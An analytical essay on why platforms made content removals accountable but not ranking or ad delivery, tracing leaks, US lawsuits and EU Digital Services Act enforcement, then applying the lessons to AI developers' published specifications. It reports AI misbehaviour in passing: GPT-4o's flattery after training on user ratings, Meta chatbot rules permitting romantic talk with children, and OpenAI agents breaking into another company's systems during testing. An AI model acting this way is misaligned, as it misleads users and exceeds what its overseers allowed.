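In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes a related problem in American workplaces. Civil rights laws prohibited discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded by adopting written policies and internal grievance procedures. Over time, judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, even when they did little to prevent discrimination. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations the law is meant to regulate help determine what it means.

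Her theory suggests that by offering appeals and publishing reports on removals, platforms taught the public to equate accountability with those procedures. Regulators and campaigners would then have asked for a better appeals process and paid less attention to ranking.

The timing does not fit this account well, because outside critics set the standard for enforcement data and companies later met part of it. In 2015, Ranking Digital Rights was already looking for data on how companies enforced their own rules, but none of the companies it ranked published any. Google, Microsoft and Twitter released limited figures in 2016, and Facebook joined them in more systematic reporting in 2018.

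The critics were slower to develop a standard for algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights, which had also started with what was easier to see, published its draft indicators only in October 2019, after consulting more than 90 experts.

Edelman's theory may better explain why the gap lasted. It also fits part of the US housing settlement, under which an outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance using aggregated figures that Meta supplies.

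### Arguments that the gap was reasonable

The accountability gap is a difference in procedure, and some of it may be justified. The most common justification is that people will exploit whatever a company reveals about ranking, but this applies less to general principles than to the signals that identify spam. By 2020, Google Search, Bing and Yandex had all published high-level explanations of their main ranking factors, such as relevance and quality.

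An appeal against ordinary ranking is also hard to define. A reviewer can reverse a removal, but an allowed post has a different position in each viewer's feed, and the software may recalculate that position whenever the viewer opens the app. If the post's author won an appeal, the company would have to decide which viewers should see the post and whose posts to move down to make room. Audits of the whole system would make more sense than individual appeals.

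Removal may deserve more process than lower ranking because it is more severe. It takes a post away from everyone, including people looking for it, and can lead to penalties against the account, while lower ranking usually leaves the post available. This difference justifies giving an individual more rights after a removal, but it does not justify less scrutiny of ranking as a whole, because a small change to everyone's feed can have a larger total effect than thousands of removals.

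Nine of the 14 platforms in the 2020 index did give some information about whether they used algorithms to curate, recommend or rank content, according to Biddle and Zhang. Facebook and Twitter both published general descriptions of the factors that affected their main feeds, though Biddle and Zhang considered them vague and fragmented.

More disclosure might not have made the systems easy to understand. The researcher Vladan Joler, who mapped how Facebook's algorithms probably worked, told Biddle and Zhang that even with all the mathematical functions it would be "really hard to understand" how they influence society.

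### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The *Executive Summary* reports that eleven of the 14 companies in the 2025 index disclosed nothing about ads they had removed for breaking their content policies. Commercial interest is a plausible explanation, because such figures would prompt questions about how much a company earned from prohibited ads before removing them. Weak public demand is another, since few users know when a platform removes an ad. The risk of manipulation and the difficulty of defining a ranking decision cannot explain the omission, because publishing the total would give manipulators almost no help and removed ads are no harder to count than removed posts.

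The effect of a legal duty is easier to isolate because Meta delivered housing, job and credit ads through the same kind of auction, but only housing ads came under the court-supervised settlement, with numerical targets and an outside reviewer. In the test by Imana and colleagues, Meta's system reduced disparities more for housing ads than for the others. The lack of a comparable duty helps explain why the gap persisted for other ads, whatever first caused it.

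With removals, the affected person knew about the decision and a reviewer could reverse it. Together, these two features explain more than either does alone. Demotion helps separate them, because a reviewer could reconsider the demotion of a single post, yet the person who posted it generally received no notice or appeal. BuzzFeed noticed the harm but had no single decision to contest.

The evidence does not show whether platforms kept ordinary ranking secret because users could not easily observe it or because it was commercially valuable. On a platform funded by advertising, ranking is both hard for users to observe and a source of revenue, so either explanation predicts that the company will disclose little. The predictions differ only where one condition holds without the other, as may be the case for an AI developer that trains its models on user feedback but earns its money from subscriptions.

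## How leaks, courts and European law opened ranking and advertising to scrutiny

The public learned of Facebook's ranking weights, and of Meta's limit on how much revenue scam enforcement could cost it, only through leaked documents. US lawsuits over app design and the EU's Digital Services Act have also given outsiders some power over ranking and advertising.

### Frances Haugen's disclosure

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, including research reports, presentations and employee discussions. She gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies,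 which a group of news organizations obtained.

Haugen sent Facebook's research on its news feed to a financial regulator because no US agency supervised ranking, whereas securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors and protects people who report it. She therefore argued in her complaints that Facebook's statements to investors about its products contradicted its own research.

Besides the ranking weights and the cross-check program, the documents revealed research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. According to one internal slide, the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only the much smaller group of girls who had already reported such problems.

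That September, Facebook paused plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13 and asked the Oversight Board to review cross-check. Changes in ranking that resulted from the leak are harder to find. Facebook had already cut the weight of the angry reaction in 2020, a year before the public learned of it, and Congress passed no law on ranking afterward. The leak also did not lead to the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had proposed in December 2020.

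A leak also shows a system only as it was when someone copied the files. Facebook had no duty to disclose its 2022 weights, and outsiders could not find them out without another leak.

### US lawsuits over product design

Lawyers have tried to avoid Section 230 immunity by suing platforms as designers of defective products rather than as publishers of their users' posts.

The model for these cases is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2021. Three young men had died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court let the case proceed because the claim was about a feature Snap had built and did not depend on anything a user had posted. It did not decide whether the filter was defective.

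The theory is easiest to apply when a feature would be harmful whatever posts it carried. A parent can object to an endless feed, for example, without objecting to any post in it. The theory is harder to apply to ranking, because ranking means choosing among users' posts, and a company can reply that publishers do the same.

In 2023, two California judges disagreed over how far Section 230 protects platforms from claims about their design. Each was overseeing a large group of lawsuits claiming that social media had harmed young people. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled on each feature separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 blocked claims about algorithms that promote addictive use. The state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed a broader negligence claim, reasoning that the features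 could harm users regardless of the content they saw.

New Mexico got around the immunity another way, by suing Meta under the state's consumer protection law, partly over what the company had told the public about safety. Section 230 shields a company from liability for other people's posts, but not for its own statements.

In 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, according to *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026). The cases focused on features such as autoplay, infinite scrolling and personalized recommendations. Companies that had treated these features as product strategy now had to defend them to juries.

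Even so, verdicts provide limited accountability for ranking. A verdict establishes whether a company harmed particular people or broke a particular state's law, but it does not require the company to publish its ranking rules or tell authors when their posts are demoted. A trial verdict also does not bind other courts, and higher courts may accept a First Amendment defense. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior. A feed ranked purely by engagement would come close to that description.

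### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act imposes duties on all online platforms without requiring anyone to prove an injury. It adds more for "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The extra duties began to apply to the first of these companies in August 2023.

| Purpose | Content rules | Ranking and advertising |
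|---|---|---|
| Public explanation | Moderation policies in the terms of service (Article 14) | Main ranking parameters (Article 27) and main reasons a person sees an ad (Article 26) |
| Individual decisions | Reasons (Article 17), an appeal to the company (Article 20) and a certified outside body (Article 21) | The same rights for some demotions, but none for ordinary ranking |
| User choice | None | A ranking option not based on profiling (Article 38) |
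| Harm from the whole system | Risk assessment (Article 34) and mitigation (Article 35) | The same two articles, which also cover advertising systems |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit (Article 37) and data for researchers (Article 40) | The same, plus a public repository of ads (Article 39) |

The Act requires a company to give reasons and allow an appeal when it demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the company's terms, as it must when it removes one. Suppose the woman who filmed the protest lives in Lyon. Meta must tell her why and let her contest the decision if it demotes her video for breaking its terms, but not if it ranks the video lower because its models predict that her friends will not be interested.

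People have used these rules in court. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Act by reducing the visibility of a user's account without giving him adequate reasons. But the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue large platforms for breaches of the Act while the Commission is also enforcing it (Peers, 2026).

The risk duties are aimed at harms that no individual appeal would reveal. Every year a very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. According to Peers, the main categories include illegal content; effects on human rights, elections and public security; and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The company must then reduce the risks it finds and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. Douek recommended a similar approach when she argued for regulating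 systems as well as single decisions.

A company can meet its duty under Article 27 to explain its ranking by giving a general description. The company must state the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but not the numerical weights. It can change the ranking as long as it updates the description.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission supervises the largest services itself. It can ask for information, open proceedings, issue preliminary findings, and then either fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue or accept binding commitments.

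In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives three grounds. X misled users by selling its blue checkmark to anyone without verifying who they were. Its ad repository was hard to use and contained incorrect information. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to data.

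Two of the decision's three grounds concerned tools that would let outsiders study X, and the decision did not criticize how X ranked posts. Starting with these tools may be sensible, since researchers can't test a company's claims about ranking or ads without data. The Commission opened a separate investigation into X's recommender systems and Grok in January 2026, according to its register of designated services. In July, it accepted X's plan to correct the earlier breaches.

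X, Musk and related companies filed three cases against the fine on February 16, 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The applicants in one case argue that the Commission read the article on researcher access too broadly and failed to allow for the novelty of the alleged offense, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission said it had a solid case and would defend it.

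#### Meta's four cases

The Commission's cases against Meta cover appeals, the protection of children, addictive design and scam ads. They have moved at different speeds.

The case about reporting and appeals has ended with commitments from Meta, which the Commission made legally binding on November 30, 2026. The Commission had found in October 2025 that users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will be able to report illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, write an explanation when they appeal, and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes.

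The case about addictive design is the closest any regulator has come to telling a large platform what to optimize its ranking for. In preliminary findings in July 2026, the Commission said Meta had failed to assess how autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalized recommendations affect users' health. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less "engagement-oriented", according to KIRO 7's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*.

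Meta disputes the findings, saying the Commission overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. The Commission had already said that users can easily dismiss the time reminders and that the parental tools require time and technical skill. Duffy cites some independent support for the Commission's view. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. Meta answered that the time reminder, one of the tools the researchers criticized, was working as designed.

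On December 3, 2026, the Commission also issued preliminary findings on scam advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of views in the EU. Reuters had published Meta's leaked internal estimates a year earlier, but the Commission had been investigating deceptive ads on Meta's platforms since before the leak, in April 2024.

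The reporting and appeals case and the deceptive advertising case began in the same proceedings, but only the first has reached a binding result. Resistance from Meta could explain the difference, since better appeals cost it much less than lost advertising. The number of clicks in a reporting form is also easier to agree on and check than a limit on scam ads.

#### The quality of risk reports and audits

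Much of the Act depends on companies describing their own risks honestly. The best evidence that they may not is the €200 million fine the Commission gave Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2026 for inadequately assessing the risk of illegal products. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* reports that, under a plan agreed in October, Temu must produce a risk analysis tailored to its platform and use "reliable metrics". It must also examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods.

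These are basic requirements, and Temu had been subject to the risk rules for well over a year. In November the Commission found, again provisionally, that Temu was also doing too little to reduce the risks. Soares (2026), in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*, explains that this breach is separate from the one Temu was fined for, which was failing to identify the risks. The new findings concern Temu's measures against them, such as penalties that close a seller's store but let the seller open another.

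Audits have not prevented such failures. Meta's services had been subject to yearly audits for almost three years when the Commission concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll. The auditors may have raised the same problem, but they cannot force changes, because the Act lets a company reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, much as Meta pays the firm that reviewed its housing ads in the United States.

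By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings but fined only three companies, X, Temu and the marketplace AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The fines totaled €870 million. Critics call this hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties. The Act has had more effect than the number of fines suggests, since companies have changed their practices to avoid being fined.

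### How the Act reaches ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

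The EU drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed, so the Commission had to fit it into an existing category. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this but often answers without searching. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission therefore called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

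From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo yearly audits and give data to approved researchers. If it uses recommender systems, it must offer an option without profiling. Because it sells ads, it must also keep a public repository of them.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people do not use ChatGPT mainly for search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging, and OpenAI could argue for a similar division between search and chat. But the risk assessment must include the service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. They also argue that the assessment should cover the design of the underlying model either way, from its training data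 to how it ranks its output, because that design affects the information people receive.

If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to assess whether its training objective encourages sycophancy, since the Act covers harm to mental well-being. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and the Commission has not said it will ask for such an assessment.

The designation may do less for individual users. The Act's rights to an internal appeal and an outside dispute body apply to online platforms, but the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. A user whose request ChatGPT refuses, or a publisher whose website it never cites, may therefore have no right to appeal. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it hosts custom applications that users create, which could support wider rights. Otherwise, ChatGPT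 as a system would come under legal oversight before users could appeal single decisions, the reverse of what happened on social media.

The Act lets researchers collect data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This is useful on X, where most posts are public, but conversations with ChatGPT are private. Researchers studying ChatGPT will therefore probably depend more on formal requests for internal data, which only vetted researchers can make.

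The Commission's register, updated on November 6, 2026, lists no other stand-alone AI assistant, so Anthropic's Claude has none of these extra duties. But an assistant inside a designated service can be subject to that service's duties under the Act. The research group AlgorithmWatch, for example, is using its right to data to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search take readers away from news sites. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is.

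### How far the law has closed the gap

The scores below use the same six elements as before and describe large platforms in late 2026.

| Element | Ranking in the EU | Ad delivery in the EU | Ranking in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Stated reasons | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Appeal | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Outside review | Partial | Partial | Partial |
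| Enforcement data | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Legal duty | Present | Present | Partial |

If partial credit counts as half a point, ranking scored 0.5 out of 6 in early 2023. It now scores 3.5 in the EU and 1.5 in the US, compared with 5 for Meta's content rules. Ad delivery has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 in the EU. These totals are rough because an audit counts as much as an appeal.

Most of the partial scores for ranking in the EU come from demotions, where authors now have rights and companies must report on their decisions. For ordinary ranking, companies must describe the system in general terms, undergo an audit and manage risk. The law covers individual decisions and the system as a whole, but companies still choose the weights.

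Ad delivery scores lower because nobody can appeal against not seeing an ad, and the repositories do not reveal who missed it.

The US scores are generous, since outside review and legal duty each get partial credit because of the two verdicts, which a higher court could overturn. US ad delivery has no column because little has changed there outside the housing settlement.

The EU scores could also fall. If the EU's General Court accepts X's argument on access to data, researchers will find it harder to check companies' risk reports, and the Commission will have to rely more on its own investigations and on auditors whom the companies pay.

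## What the platform record predicts, and what AI specifications cover

The platforms' record supports five predictions about AI developers that publish specifications. The scholarship behind these predictions is about social media, so extending its arguments to AI is an inference.

### Five predictions

The prediction about coverage is that AI developers' public rules will be most detailed where someone can dispute a single output, and least detailed on training objectives and revenue. This applies Douek's criticism of case-by-case review to AI. A user can dispute a refused request, but a change to the training objective alters millions of answers slightly, so there is no single answer to dispute. It would count against the prediction if a developer published rules about its training rewards that were as specific as its rules about answers.

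The drift prediction is that where a published rule conflicts with a metric the company optimizes, a model's behavior will follow the metric until outsiders notice. An audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking diverged from users' stated preferences. Training on user ratings could likewise make a model diverge from a written rule, because it rewards whatever users rate highly. The prediction would fail if developers regularly caught such conflicts themselves. OpenAI did catch one problem in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

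The disclosure prediction is that the public will learn the important facts about optimization from leaks, courts and statutes. It extends Ranking Digital Rights' findings on algorithms and NetLab's conclusion that transparency is a corporate choice to AI developers, because they have the same commercial reasons as platforms to keep their training rewards private. If a developer regularly and voluntarily published what it rewards its models for, that would be evidence against the prediction. Among the platforms, X is already a partial exception because it released its ranking weights.

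The revenue prediction, drawn from Maréchal and Biddle's account of the platforms' business model, is that where no published rule covers a decision, companies that rely on advertising will favor holding users' attention and serving advertisers. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, already extends this argument to AI. It compares chatbots with social media feeds and asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. The prediction would look wrong if assistants with and without advertising stayed alike for years in features such as the length of answers and prompts to continue a conversation.

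The revision prediction is that companies will change their published rules when their interests change. Gowder argues that a company keeps a self-imposed constraint only while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. "Interests" has to mean commercial interests here, because if it included avoiding bad publicity, almost any revision would fit the prediction. A developer keeping a rule after it became expensive would be evidence against the prediction.

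### How closely OpenAI regulates single answers

OpenAI replaced the August 2026 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its worked examples show how closely OpenAI regulates single answers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of them:

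- A user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions and keep the pregnancy private.
- A user who once asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check first, then order the cake if he confirms.
- A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model must not invent a death in the family.

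A reader can give the model any of these requests and compare its answer with the text. OpenAI does this systematically with the evaluations that Guo and Wolfe presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) and has published a chart of the results by section.

Each rule also has one of five formally ranked levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them during a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. System rules come next, followed by developer and user rules. Guidelines come last, and the model may set them aside based on context alone. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but the rules on truthfulness and objectivity are at the user level, so only an explicit instruction can change them.

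OpenAI also acknowledges what the Spec leaves out. Its March 2026 explanation states that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and that it does not fully cover the training stack or "every internal policy distinction". This is a more modest claim than one OpenAI researcher had made privately. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz asked about details missing from the public text. He reports that the researcher, whom he does not name, said the public text was the full final Spec, and that the missing details were adjustments made during training, which OpenAI would add in time. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to say so officially.

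The distinction between model and product matters because users cannot tell which one produced an answer. On the day OpenAI published the October revision, it also updated GPT-6 to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements, the change applied to users who were on the Free and Go plans or not signed in. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it affected only the model that takes over when a user reaches the message limit. The Spec had warned against flattery for well over a year, but the public learned from a release note how much flattery OpenAI was removing and for which users.

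### "No other objectives"

OpenAI's rule on revenue is in a section called "No other objectives", which the company added in September 2025 and gave root authority. In the October 2025 text, the model "must not adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals" beyond those that follow from its instructions and the Spec. The first example of a forbidden goal is "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". Others include avoiding shutdown, accumulating computing power and acting as an enforcer of morality.

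Because of the conflict of interest, OpenAI tells the model to avoid steering users toward paid options unless those options clearly fit the users' stated goals and circumstances. The model may still recommend a paid plan to someone who needs one.

The ban covers revenue for companies that make language models, but not for businesses that build products on them. In another example, a shop tells the model to promote its own goods and not to mention competitors. The model should comply, because the shop is a developer and its instructions outrank the customer's. OpenAI says it gives developers this much freedom because those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. A customer talking to the shop's assistant therefore gets much less protection from commercial steering than a reader might expect from the words "no other objectives".

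The October 2025 section does not mention time on site, but OpenAI's March 2026 explanation describes the commitment as also covering "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. An hour of tutoring probably is, and an hour of idle conversation might be if the user enjoyed it. Facebook similarly had to decide which social interactions were "meaningful", and it did so with weights that it did not publish.

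The rule applies differently to the model and to the company. As an instruction to the model, it concerns the goals the model pursues. But a company can train a model on a measure that happens to raise revenue without giving the model the goal of raising it. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions that answer equally well, and users return 3% more often to the one that ends each answer with a tempting offer to continue. If OpenAI releases that version, the model has only learned a habit of making such offers. Whether OpenAI has kept its commitment depends on why it chose that version and whether the extra conversations helped anyone.

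Something like this habit has appeared in practice. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI did not explain in the release note how the model acquired these phrases. They may have come from ordinary internet text or from users' ratings, but outsiders cannot tell.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond "directly measurable model behavior" and cover its intentions in training. The table compares these commitments with the rest of its published material.

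| Matter | What OpenAI publishes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Detailed rules with worked examples | Whether the model follows them |
| Conflicts between instructions | Five levels of authority | Whether the model follows them |
| System messages in ChatGPT | A promise never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity | Answers, but not necessarily the messages |
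| Default thinking time | Notices of some changes | Speed, but not the tests behind a change |
| Training objective | A statement of intent | Almost nothing directly |

OpenAI's own interests appear in one other place, the October 2025 overview, where one of the three goals was to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says the overview does not directly instruct the model but should help resolve ambiguity in the rules, so the company's exposure to lawsuits or embarrassment can legitimately affect how an ambiguous rule applies. Meta has the same interest in its Community Standards but did not list it among their aims.

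The strict version of the coverage prediction is false because OpenAI has a public rule on revenue and a public statement about its training. The weaker version, that these topics get the least coverage, fits well, but a document about behavior would naturally contain more about behavior than about training. OpenAI says it leaves out training methods because they may change when the desired behavior does not. That is a good reason to omit the format of internal data, but a weaker one to omit whether users' ratings contribute to the reward, since OpenAI could state this in a sentence and update it when it changed.

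The October 2026 revision is better evidence, because OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company wants style to adapt to each user, and treats users' feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. This is sensible, since no single style suits everyone. It also means that part of the model's behavior now depends on measured preferences instead of a written rule. OpenAI kept a firmer rule on objectivity. The model may take a political perspective if a user asks for one, but it must not infer the request from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

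### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic writes it mainly for Claude, while OpenAI says it writes the Model Spec primarily for people. The constitution relies on explanation and judgment and has a short list of absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the Model Spec's October revision widened the difference.

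This makes Anthropic's text harder to enforce as a rule. A critic can show that a model invented a death in the family, but would find it harder to show that it lacked good judgment. Anthropic is more forthcoming about commercial interests, though. It tells Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. It does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. It also rejects engagement that relies on compulsion, and admits that a wiser civilization would probably develop AI with less commercial pressure.

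Anthropic's constitution applies to the company's general-access models but not to some specialized ones. It describes training only in outline and does not say how much weight different rewards receive. Advertising cannot explain this omission, because Anthropic earns its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers. The omission gives some support to the view that companies disclose little about optimization because outsiders cannot easily see it, although trade secrecy would explain it equally well.

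Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly list kinds of output the app should avoid. They resemble content rules for a machine more than a full specification.

xAI chose a different layer to publish. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began posting its system prompts online. Readers could then see instructions of a kind that OpenAI's Spec leaves out. As with X's ranking code, they could see the setting but had no principle to judge it by, and xAI could change it without contradicting anything it had promised.

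### Meta's unpublished chatbot standards

Meta had written detailed behavior rules for its chatbots, but the public learned about them from a leak. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

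The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. They also allowed false statements about real people if the chatbot said they were untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children were mistakes and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

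The case closely resembles the 2017 leak of Facebook's moderation manuals, although Facebook published its enforcement guidelines within a year of that leak.

The case fits the prediction that important facts come from leaks. But these rules covered single answers, which should be the easiest part of a developer's conduct to make public. The coverage prediction therefore applies only to developers that publish specifications, and it does not explain why some publish and others don't. OpenAI also had internal rules before it had public ones, but it published without waiting for a leak. It wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the first draft reflected documentation it had already been using.

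### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company earns points for each of 100 criteria it meets. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

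The researchers found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models were used and what effects they had. Platforms were similarly secretive about how they built their algorithms, but the comparison is imperfect because training data and computing power are inputs, and a company could disclose both without revealing what it rewards.

The 2025 edition had new criteria and included several companies for the first time, so the fall in the average does not show that every company became more secretive. IBM's score is more informative because it shows that a developer can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for documentation that ordinary ChatGPT users do not request.

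### How the Model Spec has changed

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec often enough to test the revision prediction. The table lists the main public versions.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft |
| February 2025 | Far longer text, with more emphasis on intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | Root authority, rules for agents and "No other objectives" |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant |
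| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules for teenagers and a section on capabilities and limits |
| October 2026 | Five values, new guidance on oversight and memory, and most style guidance removed |

The February 2025 version ran to 63 pages, up from 10, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. It encouraged models to discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them, and OpenAI was considering whether to allow some kinds of adult content. Both changes could attract more customers to ChatGPT, which fits the prediction. They also fit OpenAI's stated belief in intellectual freedom, and the text alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

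Several later changes added restrictions. The October 2025 version discouraged language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant, although such users might well spend more time with it. The ban on pursuing revenue came a few months before OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and in March 2026 OpenAI still described the commitment as in force. A company that rewrote its rules whenever they became inconvenient might have quietly dropped it, but the rule has probably cost OpenAI little so far, since it does not stop the company from selling ads or subscriptions.

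Public opinion has also had some influence. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. Facebook consulted its users less when it wrote its early rules, but OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

The clearest weakening came in October 2026, when OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. The company increasingly sells agents that act on a user's behalf, and a rule that nobody can override could hinder those agents. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted that it might make no practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

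The same revision tightened other rules. OpenAI added a section on supporting human oversight and correction, and told the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the revision in the context of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI now had more reason to show that it could control its agents, as well as to make them more useful.

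The record so far only weakly supports the prediction about revisions. OpenAI has loosened some rules in ways that suit its business and has added others that might reduce use of its products. No version of its specification shows it abandoning a commitment that had become very expensive, perhaps because no commitment has become that expensive.

Readers can at least see the changes, because OpenAI keeps the text and a changelog in a public repository. Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor and found that the red-line principles were unchanged but the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious were gone. OpenAI had included those sections under style guidance, and he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. When OpenAI published the February 2025 version, it said it would no longer write a blog post for every update, so readers have to check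 the repository or the release notes to be sure of seeing them all.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because they force a company to make any change explicit. Meta's hateful conduct policy was also published, and critics still could not prevent the changes of January 2025. All OpenAI staff can propose changes to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

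## Training on user feedback compared with engagement ranking

In April 2025, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train GPT-4o, then the default model. The resulting update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode is the clearest test so far of the drift prediction, that a model's behavior will follow a metric over a published rule when the two conflict. OpenAI also explained what had gone wrong, so the episode is a test of the disclosure prediction too.

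### How feedback becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that OpenAI's software rates highly.

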